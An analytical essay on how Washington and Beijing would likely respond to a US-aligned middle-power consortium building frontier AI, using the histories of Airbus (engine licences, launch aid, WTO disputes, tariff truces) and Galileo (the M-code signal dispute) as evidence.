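# How the United States and China would likely react to an allied AI pole: evidence from past autonomy projects

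## What an allied AI pole would be, and how a superpower can respond to one

An allied AI pole is a group of US-aligned countries that together develop frontier AI (the most capable AI models) under their own control. No such pole operates as of December 2026. American and Chinese companies build the leading models, and most other countries buy access to them or download the published ones. Under several proposals from 2025 and 2026, middle powers (economically advanced or influential states other than the United States and China) would pool money, chips and researchers to build their own models. The usual candidates are the EU states, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Australia and the United Kingdom.

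Whether an allied AI pole could succeed depends partly on how Washington and Beijing would respond. Nobody has tried to build one at full scale, so most of the evidence has to come from earlier autonomy projects, in which allies built for themselves something they had relied on a superpower to supply. The best known are Airbus, the European aircraft maker, and Galileo, the EU's satellite navigation system. To use them as a guide to AI, we need to define the proposal fairly exactly and use consistent terms for the reactions.

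### The proposal and its price

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), a memo published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative in November 2025, argues for an institution through which "AI bridge powers" would develop frontier AI together. These are countries that have substantial research talent, data and computing hardware but are too small to sustain frontier development alone. The memo leaves the list of founding members open. Members would share a few core facilities, contribute money, hardware, data or staff, and license the resulting models among themselves. The economic argument is that the cost of training a model is fixed however many people later use it, while the cost of running it grows with the number of users. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, a companion article on the OECD's AI site,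 compares training to writing a book and use to printing copies, so countries can train a model together and each run it themselves.

Leicht (2026), an analyst at the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, describes a much larger version in the June 2026 essay *The Moonshot*. Leicht estimates that it would cost roughly $500 billion over four years. More than half, $275–300 billion, would buy and house about 3 million AI chips of the same class as Nvidia's recent Blackwell generation, drawing 5 to 6 gigawatts of power. Staff would cost another $65 billion, and $80 billion would go on electricity subsidies, dividends and local payments to maintain voters' support. The EU, Canada and Australia would form the core. Leicht would also invite the UK, Japan and South Korea, but doubts that they would reliably join because they need American security guarantees. The essay is deliberately ambiguous,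 so some readers may take it as a plan and others as a demonstration that the plan is absurd. Leicht expects that governments will not pay for it.

Leicht's cost estimate is about an order of magnitude higher than that of Abecassis and colleagues because it covers more of a laboratory's work. Abecassis and colleagues project the price of a single leading training run (from $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028) and of a single leading computing cluster (from $3 billion to $20.6 billion), and they expect infrastructure investments in the tens of billions. They also hope that clever methods will replace some of the spending, citing the Chinese developer DeepSeek and France's Mistral. Leicht also counts experiments, further training after the final run, and the computing power for the AI agents that now do much of a laboratory's coding. He says his figures "might be off by a lot", but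 he is fairly confident of their order of magnitude. His estimate is probably the better guide to the cost of staying at the frontier, since Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge in their notes that a leading developer may undertake several such runs and clusters in a year.

Even $500 billion, or $125 billion a year, would not match American spending. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) forecasts that capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle will exceed $700 billion in 2026. This comparison slightly overstates the American lead, because much of the companies' hardware serves billions of customers and a new project would have few at first. Still, the realistic aim is to be near the front, with guaranteed access for the members.

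Governments have agreed to something far smaller. European countries plan a joint public-private laboratory for frontier models, the European Future AI Lab, with initial funding of just over €1 billion and a start in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*. Leicht's total is some four hundred times as large. Although that compares a four-year budget for a whole industry with a laboratory's initial funding, a superpower deciding whether to react would notice the gap too. If Washington ignored the laboratory, that would be little evidence of how it would treat the larger project.

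### Where the computing power is

Compute, meaning the chips and data centres that train and run AI models, is the scarcest of the inputs. Abecassis and colleagues give the United States about 75% of the world's AI compute, China 15% and the EU 5%. Their chart for October 2025 shows capacity equal to 1,079,000 H100s (an older Nvidia chip) in the United States, 231,000 in China and 79,000 in the other six G7 countries combined. These numbers come from the research group Epoch AI's database of computing clusters and are better read as proportions than as complete counts. Leicht's 3 million chips would be nearly forty times the figure for the other six G7 countries, and each chip would be more powerful than an H100.

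A pole that begins with a twentieth of the world's compute would not threaten anyone's lead for some years, so the superpowers could find it easy to ignore. It would also have to buy its chips largely from one of the two powers it wants independence from. The *Blueprint*'s notes make clear that "sufficient computing power" means American-made processors. National projects have the same problem. Brookings points out that Noetra, a Japanese initiative to build models for robotics and industry, plans a cluster of about 27,500 Nvidia chips, which would leave it exposed to US jurisdiction. An allied AI laboratory may therefore need an American export licence to train a model, whereas airlines could buy an Airbus without Boeing's consent.

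### Neighbouring arrangements

Two other kinds of scheme go by similar names, and they would draw different reactions.

One arrangement is a coalition under American leadership. At a closed-door G7 lunch in June 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a US-led alliance to set rules for AI. *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Canada was in favour and that nothing binding came of it. Allies in such a coalition might gain a say over the rules and perhaps better access, but they would not own a frontier model or have any autonomy for Washington to object to.

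The other is the national "sovereign AI" programme. Goldman (2026), in *Cohere's European push highlights the rise of AI's middle powers*, counts Canada, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea, Israel and the United Arab Emirates among the countries trying to build alternatives to American and Chinese systems. These efforts share the motive of an allied pole but not its scale. *Airbus for AI* (Tan, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) gives three reasons they tend to fall short. Spending $30 million on a public model or $500 million on a public data centre is not enough to compete with the leading laboratories. National champions struggle to sell outside their home market, and a foreign company can buy the successful ones, as the American chipmaker AMD bought Finland's Silo. When the paper was written, Mistral's chatbot had less than 4% of the market even in France.

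Their remedy is to merge the national efforts into one company, with a single product strategy and local subsidiaries. This company would be an allied pole in structure, but it would start cautiously, with four laboratories, and build demand for existing open models before attempting a $2 billion frontier model of its own. Brookings recommends that middle powers stay out of the frontier race, pool selected capabilities, concentrate on robotics and critical infrastructure, and keep using American and Chinese models where that is safe and cheap. Leicht thinks such half measures are misguided, because a model some months behind the frontier is no substitute if Washington cuts off access to the frontier, and importing is cheaper if it doesn't.

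That disagreement also affects how the superpowers would react. Washington gains a customer if the project sells industrial software and buys American chips, but a project that aims at frontier models is a competitor and possibly a security worry, because the same models have military and intelligence uses. "Allied AI pole" here means the frontier project, whatever its legal form.

### Five ways to respond

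A superpower facing an allied AI pole might accelerate, bandwagon or negotiate. The usual meaning of "bandwagon" in international relations does not fit this case.

*Bandwagoning for Profit* (Schweller, 1994) traces the history of the term "bandwagoning". Kenneth Waltz, whose *Theory of International Politics* (1979) brought it into the field, used it to mean joining the stronger coalition, as opposed to "balancing", which is allying with the weaker one. Stephen Walt then redefined it as aligning with the source of danger. In his sense, a vulnerable state gives in to the power that threatens it, makes lopsided concessions and accepts a subordinate role. Walt's *Testing theories of alliance formation* (1988) argues that theories based only on relative strength leave out other important factors and so predict alliances badly. Schweller replied that Walt's definition was closer to capitulation,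 and that it missed states that join the winning side because they want something. Italy, for example, declared war on France in 1940 to gain spoils rather than safety.

In all these accounts, the state that bandwagons is usually the weaker party. If the United States or China joined an allied AI pole, it would be the stronger one. Waltz's definition would not count that as bandwagoning, and if Beijing sided with the pole against the United States, he would call it balancing. Walt's definition doesn't fit either, because a consortium of middle powers would hardly threaten a superpower's survival. Schweller's motive still applies, since he holds that states may join because they expect to gain, even without a threat. From here on, a superpower bandwagons when it joins, buys from or aligns with the new pole instead of opposing it. The gain might be technology, a market or, for Beijing, some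 distance between Washington and its allies.

All three options assume that the project goes ahead and the superpower adapts to it, but a state that controls the chips need not accept this. According to Brookings, Washington could threaten licence conditions on advanced processors, tighter end-use rules in cloud contracts, pressure through security relationships, and measures under Section 232, the US law that permits import restrictions on national security grounds. Leicht also expects American pressure, along with generous offers to individual members if they defect. An observer using only the original three options would have to class a denied licence as "negotiate" or leave it out, and would probably count a rival club run from Washington as joining. The list therefore needs two more categories. Obstructing means trying to stop or weaken the project. Co-opting means drawing the project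 or its members into an arrangement that the superpower leads.

| Response | What an observer would see | What would not be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | Budget rises, new programmes or earlier deadlines that officials justify by pointing to the allied project | Growth that was already under way, or that officials justify by the other superpower |
| Bandwagon | Purchases, investment or membership on terms the allies set | Membership of a body that the superpower runs |
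| Negotiate | Signed terms on subsidies, technical standards, market access or security limits | Talks in which the only demand is that the project stop |
| Obstruct | Tariffs, trade cases, denied or conditional licences, warnings to member governments | A measure with other aims that happens to hurt the allies |
| Co-opt | Rival clubs, exclusivity rules, special access for members that leave or stay out | An ordinary trade or research agreement that leaves the project alone |

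Some of these distinctions are hard to draw in practice. Bandwagoning and co-opting can both look like partnership, but they differ in who sets the rules and who could expel whom. Many likely members of an allied pole have signed Pax Silica, the US-led grouping on AI supply chains launched in December 2025, but this is not evidence that Washington has joined a project of theirs.

Obstruction and negotiation can also be hard to tell apart, because governments threaten in order to bargain. The US government can open a case under Section 301, the law that lets it investigate and penalise foreign trade practices it judges unfair, mainly to get the other side to negotiate. It makes sense to code each act by what it did at the time and to record the order. A tariff followed by a treaty would then be coded as obstruction followed by negotiation, which is more informative than either label alone.

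A superpower's policy can harm allies without being intended as a response to them. Leicht reads the June 2026 export-control order that cut foreign users off from Anthropic's newest models as a by-product of domestic US policy. Coding it as obstruction would attribute to Washington a strategy it may not have had.

### How far past cases can carry the argument

There are perhaps half a dozen usable cases, and several involve the same two parties, the United States and the EU. The cases are not independent, because officials on both sides remember the last dispute and copy from it. They can therefore show that a response is possible, what provoked it and what tended to come next, but they can't be used to put a percentage on how likely a response is.

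The choice of cases is a more serious problem. Schweller objected that Walt, who found that states mostly balance, had examined only states facing a significant external threat and so left out those that align for profit. Studying famous autonomy projects risks a similar mistake. People study Airbus and Galileo because those projects produced working aircraft and satellites. A project that a superpower stopped at the planning stage, through pressure or by drawing off a key member with an early offer, might leave little to study. The surviving cases therefore probably understate how well obstruction and co-opting work, and overstate how often a superpower ends up negotiating. The bias may not be large, since consortia also collapse from quarrels over money and factory sites without outside interference. Still, a run of negotiated endings should not by itself reassure anyone planning a new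 project.

Acts are also easier to observe than preferences. A government may sign terms because it welcomes the project, or because it tried to prevent it and failed. Walt advised looking at what states preferred to do as well as what they did. Internal papers and early exchanges are better evidence of those preferences than the final communiqué.

Acceleration is the hardest of the five to establish. The United States and China already race each other in AI, and companies also spend for commercial reasons. If an allied pole appeared in 2027 and American spending rose by a third the following year, Chinese progress, investor enthusiasm or a new generation of chips could each explain the rise. Convincing evidence would be more specific, such as a budget document that names the allied project, a deadline that moved soon after its launch, or new money for exactly the niche it had entered. Beijing's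 releases of cheap open models pose the same difficulty, because they would undercut an allied laboratory's sales whether or not anyone in China had that laboratory in mind.

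## Airbus: fifty years of trade disputes and truces, from the 1970s to 2026

Airbus began in 1970 as a consortium of French and German manufacturers, and Spanish and British companies joined later. At the time, Boeing, McDonnell Douglas and Lockheed built most of the large airliners outside the Soviet bloc, and no European manufacturer could afford to compete with them alone. European governments paid for much of the development work. In 2003 Airbus delivered more aircraft than Boeing for the first time, and the two companies have shared the market for large jets ever since. The US government has objected to Airbus's public funding for most of the company's history, alternating between trade disputes and negotiated agreements.

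### The engine licence of 1972 and 1973

In 1972 the Nixon administration refused an export licence for a jet engine core bound for France, one of the earliest American decisions about European civil aviation and one for which the White House papers survive. By the end of 1971 General Electric (GE) and Snecma, the French state engine maker that is now part of Safran, had committed to building a jet engine for short- and medium-range airliners. GE would supply the core of the F101, its engine for the US Air Force's B-1 bomber. The core, made up of the compressor, the combustor and the high-pressure turbine, is the hardest part of a jet engine to design. GE planned to send it to France in 1973, where Snecma would add French components.

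GE Aerospace's company history, *'Bowled Over With A Feather'*, attributes the main objection to George Shultz, the treasury secretary. He argued that the licence would give a foreign government critical technology that the United States had paid for, years before the engine entered service on the bomber. The Pentagon worried instead that the technology would reach the Soviet Union, according to FlightGlobal.

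GE returned in early 1973 with new terms. It would keep the core in the United States until late 1974, run the most sensitive tests there, and take charge of integrating the engine. It also offered the US government a royalty of $20,000 per engine. Meanwhile the French president, Georges Pompidou, insisted on discussing the licence at his upcoming summit with Nixon in Iceland.

Shortly before the summit, Flanigan summarised the arguments for Nixon in *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for International Economic Affairs*. The State Department wanted to grant the licence as GE had requested. The Defense Department wanted to postpone the decision, though it would have preferred to refuse the licence and press for an all-American engine. Flanigan doubted that Congress would pay for one. The engine would cost about $350 million to develop, and neither GE nor its main domestic rival, Pratt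 & Whitney, would put up that much alone, so both were looking for partners abroad. He added that American participation would "tend to forestall the formation of an all-European engine consortium". He admitted that the venture might lose the United States some of its traditional market and would make Snecma a stronger competitor in the long run.

Flanigan recommended a licence with safeguards. Shultz, who had opposed the original plan, now agreed, as did Henry Kissinger. Nixon's decision of 4 June 1973, a few days after the summit, set two conditions. France had to sign an agreement on the physical security of the technology and agree not to seek new European Community tariffs on American aircraft.

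Pompidou's pressure probably explains the timing, since the memo mentions his personal interest and France's need for an answer. It explains the terms less well. GE's changes had removed many of the security risks, and Flanigan compared the licence with a future with no all-American engine and perhaps a European one. This looks like obstruction in 1972, then a mix of negotiation and co-opting in 1973. The evidence for co-opting is one sentence among several economic arguments, so it would be wrong to treat it as the whole motive. Still, that sentence comes from a confidential paper to the president, written before anyone needed to justify the outcome in public.

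GE gained the most, at the expense of its American rival Pratt & Whitney, whose JT8D engine powered the Boeing 727 and the early 737 at the time. The joint engine, the CFM56, let GE into that market. CFM International, which GE and Snecma set up as equal owners, calls the CFM56 family the most successful line of commercial jet engines ever developed. Flanigan had forecast $80 million in royalties, which implied sales of about 4,000 engines, and CFM went on to sell more than 30,000. Boeing also benefited, because it put the CFM56 on the 737 from 1984.

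The US government eventually became a customer. CFM International's *USAF Orders CFM56 Engines Valued at $93 Million* (1997) records an order for 28 engines to refit reconnaissance and tanker aircraft, under a contract for up to 267.

Airbus also offered the CFM56 on its A320, and GE had supplied the engines for its first aircraft, the A300. Washington could in principle have cut off those engines, much as it could now cut off AI chips, but GE would have lost the sales. In the disputes that followed, Washington argued about subsidies and did not restrict engine supplies.

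### Launch aid and the agreement of 1992

Launch aid is a government loan to develop a particular new aircraft. The manufacturer repays it through a levy on each one it sells. The government recovers its money and may profit if the model sells well, but it may never recover much of the loan if sales are poor. France, Germany, Britain and Spain supported successive Airbus models in this way.

Washington called launch aid a subsidy even though Airbus was supposed to repay it. An airliner costs billions to develop before the first delivery, and Washington argued that no commercial lender would accept that much risk at such a low interest rate. Suppose a government lends €1 billion at 4% when a bank would have wanted 9%. The manufacturer saves €50 million a year in interest, and if the aircraft fails, it doesn't have to repay the rest of the loan. With enough such loans, a company can launch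 models it would otherwise have delayed or never built.

Europeans replied that Boeing also received public money. NASA and the Pentagon paid it for research that it could reuse in airliners, and American states gave it tax breaks. Boeing's defenders answered that the government was buying research for its own purposes. Trade judges later found merit in both complaints. Launch aid pays for a specific aircraft under a loan contract that a rival can cite, while the commercial value of a military research contract is much harder to measure.

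For two decades Washington mostly complained and bargained. The United States and the Europeans joined a 1979 agreement that removed tariffs on civil aircraft but left launch aid unsettled. The Reagan administration considered a Section 301 case in the mid-1980s but did not bring one. A German scheme to protect Airbus's local partner from swings in the dollar did lead to a formal American complaint under the GATT, the trade treaty that preceded the World Trade Organization (WTO). A panel sided with the United States in early 1992, and Germany dropped the scheme.

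In July 1992 the two sides signed a bilateral agreement on large civil aircraft. It capped direct government support at 33% of the cost of developing a new model, and manufacturers had to repay it within 17 years. The agreement banned new support for production. It also limited indirect support, meaning the benefit manufacturers drew from publicly funded research, to 3% of the annual turnover of each side's civil aircraft industry and 4% of any single company's.

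Each side thus accepted a limit on the kind of support the other most disliked. Washington accepted some launch aid as legitimate in return for a ceiling on that aid and a schedule for repaying it. By then Airbus had been selling aircraft for nearly twenty years, so stopping it altogether was no longer realistic. The cap on indirect support was the weaker limit, because the parties never agreed on how to count the benefit from American military and space research.

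### Litigation, tariffs and a truce, 2004 to 2021

By the 2000s, Airbus was delivering more aircraft than its American rivals (Rogelberg 2026, *The U.S. and EU could break their tariff truce*). Boeing complained that a company of that size no longer needed help to enter the market, and Airbus was preparing a new model, the A350, for which it could again seek launch aid. In October 2004 the United States withdrew from the 1992 agreement and took the EU to the WTO, and the EU filed its own case the same day. Washington and Brussels had settled their quarrel over the Galileo satellites only a few months earlier, so the break was specific to aircraft.

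Launch aid was more than thirty years old by then, but Airbus's market share had grown and Boeing was now willing to support a case. Washington had tolerated the subsidies for a long time, but became much less patient once Airbus was ahead.

The American case is WTO case DS316, and the European one, which the EU refiled in 2005, is DS353. Both sides won in part. In DS316 the judges found that launch aid had given Airbus better terms than the market would have offered, and that Boeing had lost sales as a result. They did not rule that launch aid was illegal in every form. In DS353 they found that some NASA and Pentagon research support and Washington State's tax breaks had subsidised Boeing and harmed Airbus. The main rulings came between 2010 and 2012, and the parties then spent most of another decade arguing over whether each had complied.

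The WTO can let the winner of a dispute raise tariffs on the loser's goods, up to a yearly value that reflects the harm, but it cannot fine a government. Blenkinsop reports for Reuters that the WTO authorised American tariffs on $7.5 billion of EU goods in 2019 and EU tariffs on $4 billion of American goods a year later.

The United States imposed its tariffs in October 2019, at 10% on aircraft and 25% on many other goods, and raised the aircraft rate to 15% the next spring. The EU imposed its own in November 2020. Much of the burden fell on industries unrelated to aircraft, such as European cheese and American tobacco and spirits. The tariffs led to some concessions on subsidies, but not enough to end the dispute. In 2020 Airbus agreed to pay higher interest on its French and Spanish loans for the A350, and Washington State repealed the tax break at the centre of the European case.

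In March 2021, under the new Biden administration, the two sides suspended the tariffs for four months. The American tariffs, imposed under Section 301, were then 15 to 25%, according to VATupdate's *US suspends punitive tariffs on UK and EU origin goods* (2021). On 15 June 2021, the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR, 2021) announced a longer truce, under which both sides would suspend the tariffs for five years and follow shared principles on aircraft financing. The most important principle was that any funding to develop or produce large aircraft should be on market terms. Both sides also promised an open and transparent process for research funding, and joint work against investments in aircraft by "non-market actors", meaning China.

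The truce left the legal right to retaliate in place. In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Call by United States Trade Representative Ambassador Katherine Tai* (2021), Tai explained that Washington could bring the tariffs back if European support crossed a red line. She thought the threat would help the two sides "keep each other honest", Air Freight News reported. Some trade experts told the outlet that the administration had given up valuable leverage, because the American award was nearly double the European one. Their objection has some force, since the two governments expected to resolve the dispute within five years and did not. But the United States had already used its larger award for seventeen months without reaching a settlement.

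The truce was about China as well as subsidies, because competition from China gave Washington a reason to stop fighting Europe. The disagreement about launch aid hadn't changed much, and the WTO had already ruled, so the change of administration and growing concern about Chinese aircraft probably explain most of the shift from dispute to truce.

### What happened when the truce ran out

In June 2026, days before the deadline, the two sides had still not decided whether to extend the truce. On 6 July the EU adopted a regulation, *Reglamento de Ejecución (UE) 2026/1549 de la Comisión* (2026), that suspended its tariffs again from 11 July, this time with no end date. The European Commission reasoned that the United States had not reimposed its own tariffs and that circumstances had not materially changed, but it undertook to review the decision as trade relations developed. The UK, which has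 had a separate truce with Washington since leaving the EU, confirmed in a *Notice on the cooperative framework for Large Civil Aircraft* (2026) that its arrangement would also continue.

The tariffs therefore stayed off, but the regulation set no new date for settling the dispute, whereas the five-year limit had at least required officials to revisit it.

A new dispute had started before the old truce expired. On 29 June the European Investment Bank (EIB), the EU's lending arm, announced €3 billion ($3.4 billion) for Airbus's research and development, its largest corporate loan ever. The bank's *EIB commits €3 billion to Airbus to boost Europe’s industrial base* (2026) reports that the work covers commercial and defence aviation and that a first loan of €1 billion has already been signed. According to Euronews' *Airbus loan shows Europe reclaiming strategic autonomy, EIB chief says* (2026),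 the bank's head presented the loan in explicitly political terms, as part of Europe's effort to act without depending on outside powers.

Boeing objected first. The Standard's *Boeing asks US to intervene over record EU loan to Airbus* reported that the company told the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, in a letter that the announcement had come as a surprise, four days after the EU had backed an extension of the truce. Boeing asked him to obtain the full terms and an explanation of how they fitted the 2021 deal. It also had a commercial reason to worry. Air Freight News noted that Airbus had been talking about developing a new aircraft as early as 2030. Money for general research now could reduce the cost of that aircraft later.

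Greer took up the complaint within days. USTR's *Ambassador Greer Issues Statement on the European Union Creating Uncertainty* (2026), dated 23 July, is mostly about a European fine of nearly $1 billion on Google and the EU's rules for large technology platforms. Greer also cited the Airbus loan as evidence that the EU was targeting America's most competitive companies. Washington was treating the loan and the fine as parts of one dispute, although they have little to do with each other legally.

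On 26 October Greer went further, warning that the loan risked violating the truce and complaining that his office still had no details. The next day an EU spokesperson, quoted in Naharnet's *US official warns EU Airbus loan puts trade deal at risk* (2026), said the loan was "fully in line" with the deal, supported a broad research programme, and was "not launch aid for a specific new aircraft program". The Commission promised to provide the details. Neither side had brought back its tariffs at that point.

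Whether the EU is right depends mainly on the loan's interest rate. The EIB can borrow cheaply because EU governments back it, and it may have passed some or all of that advantage on to Airbus. If Airbus is paying what a commercial bank would charge, the loan meets the central principle of 2021, whatever its size. Without the terms, both Greer's accusation and the European defence remain unproven. Marc Busch, a trade specialist at Georgetown University, told Rogelberg that there was no way Europe would back away, given that Airbus provides 135,000 European jobs. A breakdown could also endanger the broader US–EU deal of 2025, which set American tariffs on most European goods at 15%.

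Meanwhile, Washington had opened another route to tariffs. In a proclamation of 9 July (Federal Register 2026), President Trump accepted a finding that imports of commercial aircraft, engines and parts threatened national security. Section 232 would have let him impose tariffs on that basis, but he followed the commerce secretary's advice not to do so immediately. He instead ordered negotiations with trading partners and asked for a progress report within 180 days, by 5 January 2027. Trump blamed foreign governments' practices for decades of harm to American manufacturers, but the proclamation covers aircraft and parts from every country. It is therefore better evidence that Washington prefers to bargain under threat than that its policy is aimed at Airbus.

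### Did Airbus make Boeing or Washington move faster?

Boeing did respond to Airbus, though not always by speeding up. In January 1993 it began a joint study with the companies that owned Airbus of a very large aircraft, bigger than its own 747. The study ended in 1995 without a project. Boeing had concluded that too few airlines would buy such an aircraft to justify the cost. Some in Europe suspected that it had joined the study to delay Airbus, because the 747 had no rival among the largest airliners and each year of delay was profitable for Boeing. Boeing's market forecast proved correct, which makes its explanation easier to believe, but it could also have wanted to delay Airbus.

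Airbus went ahead alone and launched the A380 in 2000. Boeing offered airlines an enlarged 747, found little interest and shelved it in 2001. In 2004 it launched the 787, a mid-sized long-range aircraft that would let airlines fly directly between more cities instead of gathering passengers at a few large airports. Boeing judged demand better. Airbus delivered 251 A380s before production ended in 2021, while Boeing has delivered well over a thousand 787s. The 747-8, which Boeing launched in 2005 as a more direct reply to the A380, sold only 155. The rivalry clearly influenced what Boeing built, but it is harder to show that Boeing built the 787 sooner because of it, since airlines had their own reasons to want a more efficient aircraft.

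The best evidence of acceleration comes from the smaller jets. In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, which put new engines on an existing model. Boeing had been leaning towards an entirely new aircraft for later in the decade. In July 2011 American Airlines, until then a loyal Boeing customer, placed a huge order with Airbus, and by the end of August Boeing had launched the 737 MAX, a re-engined version of its existing 737. Competition from Airbus had made Boeing change its plans within nine months. After two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, the US House transportation committee found that pressure to compete with the A320neo had contributed to the failures in the MAX's development.

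There is much less sign that the US government sped anything up. In 1973 the Pentagon wanted to answer European ambitions with an all-American engine, but Flanigan judged that Congress would not support it. In 1999, as Airbus was closing in on Boeing, NASA ended its main research programme on a supersonic airliner, in which Boeing had lost interest. Washington State did support the 787 in 2003, with tax breaks worth about $3.2 billion over twenty years. State officials were mainly trying to stop Boeing from assembling the aircraft elsewhere in the United States, so the A380 was at most an indirect cause.

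NASA and the Pentagon funded aviation throughout, and some of that money certainly helped Boeing. But the funding had begun long before Airbus existed, and officials justified much of it on military grounds. So although Boeing accelerated at least once in response to Airbus, Washington did not. A private company loses sales as soon as a competitor's product is better, whereas the government could defend Boeing more cheaply with a trade case than by increasing its funding.

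### Beijing: buying from both and building its own

China approached Airbus as a customer. It had no large airliner industry to protect, and a second supplier gave it better prices and bargaining power. China ordered 150 A320s during Premier Wen Jiabao's visit to France in December 2005. In 2008 Airbus opened an assembly line in Tianjin, its first outside Europe, which gave Chinese partners work and experience.

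Beijing can time aircraft orders for political effect because the state has to approve large purchases. During President Trump's visit in November 2017, China announced a deal for 300 Boeing aircraft. In March 2019, during the trade war with Washington and two weeks after grounding the 737 MAX, China ordered 300 Airbus jets during Xi Jinping's visit to Paris. Chinese airlines ordered another 292 Airbus jets in July 2022, and Boeing publicly blamed geopolitics for its exclusion. In April 2025, when American tariffs on Chinese goods passed 100%, Beijing told its airlines to stop accepting Boeing deliveries. Deliveries resumed after the two governments agreed to lower tariffs. The timing of the orders is more informative than their size, because headline totals can include earlier commitments and Chinese airlines do need the aircraft.

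China's aircraft purchases have given it leverage over Europe as well as the United States. In 2012 China held up orders for dozens of Airbus wide-body jets because the EU planned to charge foreign airlines for their carbon emissions. Airbus lobbied against the charge, and that November the EU suspended it for flights to and from other continents.

China also wanted to build airliners itself, and flew a prototype, the Y-10, in 1980. In 1997 it agreed with Airbus and a Singaporean company to develop a 100-seat jet, but the partners abandoned the project the following year. In 2008 the state founded the Commercial Aircraft Corporation of China, or COMAC. Its C919, which competes with the A320 and the 737, entered airline service in 2023. COMAC is a response to dependence on both Airbus and Boeing, and China's ambition predates Airbus's success, so it would be a stretch to say that Airbus sped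 up China's efforts. Airbus made it easier for China to wait, because China could make the two companies compete for its orders while its own industry developed.

The C919 flies with a version of CFM's successor engine, the LEAP, and GE's half of that engine falls under American export controls. In early 2020 the Trump administration considered refusing GE an export licence. Forecast International's *US Gives Green Light for LEAP Engine Export to China* (2020) recounts that Trump intervened in favour of exports and that GE received the licence that April. In May 2025, during a dispute over rare-earth minerals, Washington suspended the supply of engine technology to COMAC, then restored it in July. The partnership that Nixon approved in 1973 brought Safran a large business, but because the engine contains American technology, it also gave the United States a say, decades later, over what the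 half-French CFM could sell to China.

### Coding the case

Beijing's conduct is closest to bandwagoning, because it bought Airbus aircraft and took part in assembling them, though it also bargained hard. It delayed orders in 2012 to oppose the carbon charge, so the delay doesn't count as obstruction of Airbus.

Washington's record is more mixed. The phases below overlap at the start because the engine licence and the subsidy dispute were separate matters.

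| Phase | Length | What Washington did | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 to June 1973 | About 1 year | Refused the engine licence, then granted it on conditions | Obstruct, then negotiate and co-opt |
| 1970 to July 1992 | 22 years | Complained, joined the 1979 tariff agreement, brought a case against Germany's scheme | Negotiate, with some obstruction |
| July 1992 to October 2004 | 12 years | Accepted capped support | Negotiate |
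| October 2004 to October 2019 | 15 years | Litigated at the WTO | Obstruct |
| October 2019 to March 2021 | 17 months | Imposed tariffs | Obstruct |
| March 2021 to July 2026 | 5 years and 4 months | Suspended tariffs and agreed principles | Negotiate |
| Since July 2026 | 5 months so far | Kept tariffs off, threatened to restore them, ordered talks | Negotiate, under threat |

From the 1992 agreement to December 2026, the United States spent about 18 years under negotiated terms and about 16 in litigation or imposing tariffs. The US government neither bought into Airbus nor launched a programme to outpace it. The Air Force's engine orders were the closest it came to bandwagoning, but the Air Force bought those engines from a company that was half American.

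## Galileo: how Washington moved from objection to agreement, 1999 to 2016

The EU approved Galileo, its counterpart to the American Global Positioning System (GPS), in 1999. It hoped to finish the system by 2008 and opened the first services in December 2016. Airbus had taken sales from American companies, but Galileo could also affect how American forces fought. The Pentagon was among its strongest opponents, but Washington signed an agreement with the EU in June 2004, eighteen months before Europe launched its first test satellite.

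### Why Europe wanted its own satellites

A navigation satellite continuously broadcasts the time and its own position. A receiver on the ground measures how long the signal took to arrive and calculates its distance from the satellite. The receiver needs three such distances to fix its position and a fourth to correct the error in its own clock.

The US military began developing GPS in 1973 and had it fully working by 1995. Anyone could use the basic signal for free, and telephone networks, banks and power grids came to rely on it for precise timing. But until May 2000 the military deliberately made the public signal less accurate, a practice known as selective availability. Civilian receivers were typically off by about 100 metres until the practice ended, and by about 10 metres afterwards.

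The European Commission complained that GPS was imprecise and unreliable in the far north, and that Washington could switch it off. Lindström and Gasparini (2003), in *The Galileo satellite system and its security implications*, cite an estimate that a shutdown would cost European economies €130–500 million a day. They did not find the civilian case compelling by itself, since planned improvements to GPS and Russia's GLONASS would meet most of the same needs. Europe also had industrial and political motives. The Commission expected Galileo to create about 100,000 skilled jobs, and its own satellites would let Europe conduct military operations without American help.

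Officials tended to play down the military motive, calling Galileo a civil programme under civil control. But the Commission warned in a January 2002 information note, reprinted in Times Higher Education's *Response to US action on frequencies to be used by Galileo* (2002), that without Galileo, Europe would "lose our autonomy in defence" within 20 to 30 years. The Commission also complained that an American company would sell its encryption chips only as part of complete receivers, at 10 to 50 times the price.

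*Galileo and GPS* (Lewis 2004), a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes the American view. Officials thought the United States would never switch off GPS for Europe, so they didn't believe Europe's stated motive. They suspected that Europe really wanted commercial advantage or some control over American military operations. Many also thought that European governments, whose forces had performed poorly in the Kosovo war of 1999, should spend the money on military equipment they lacked.

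### The M-code dispute

GPS and Galileo were going to share a radio band centred on 1,575.42 MHz, where the existing civilian GPS signal sits. The Pentagon planned to add a new military signal, the M-code, with its energy concentrated on either side of the centre. American forces could then jam the middle of the band in a war zone to stop an enemy using civilian GPS, while their own receivers kept using the M-code.

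Galileo was to have an open signal for the public and a secure, encrypted service, the Public Regulated Service, for police, intelligence services and other government users. The European Commission wanted to put one of the secure signals directly over the M-code, the American military's GPS signal. Jamming floods a band of spectrum with noise, so jamming either signal would jam both. If an enemy obtained secure Galileo receivers, American commanders would have to choose between letting the enemy navigate and jamming their own forces.

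Binary offset carrier (BOC) modulation splits a signal into two humps. In a label such as BOC(10,5), the first number is each hump's distance from the middle of the band, and the second is how far the hump extends to either side, both in units of 1.023 MHz. Where each signal's main energy falls can be calculated from these numbers.

| Signal | Main energy, in MHz from the middle |
|---|---|
| Existing civilian GPS signal | 0 to 1.0 |
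| M-code, BOC(10,5) | 5.1 to 15.3 |
| Galileo secure signal, European plan, BOC(10,5) | 5.1 to 15.3 |
| Galileo secure signal, 2004 agreement, BOC(15,2.5) | 12.8 to 17.9 |
| Galileo open signal, European option in 2003, BOC(2,2) | 0 to 4.1 |
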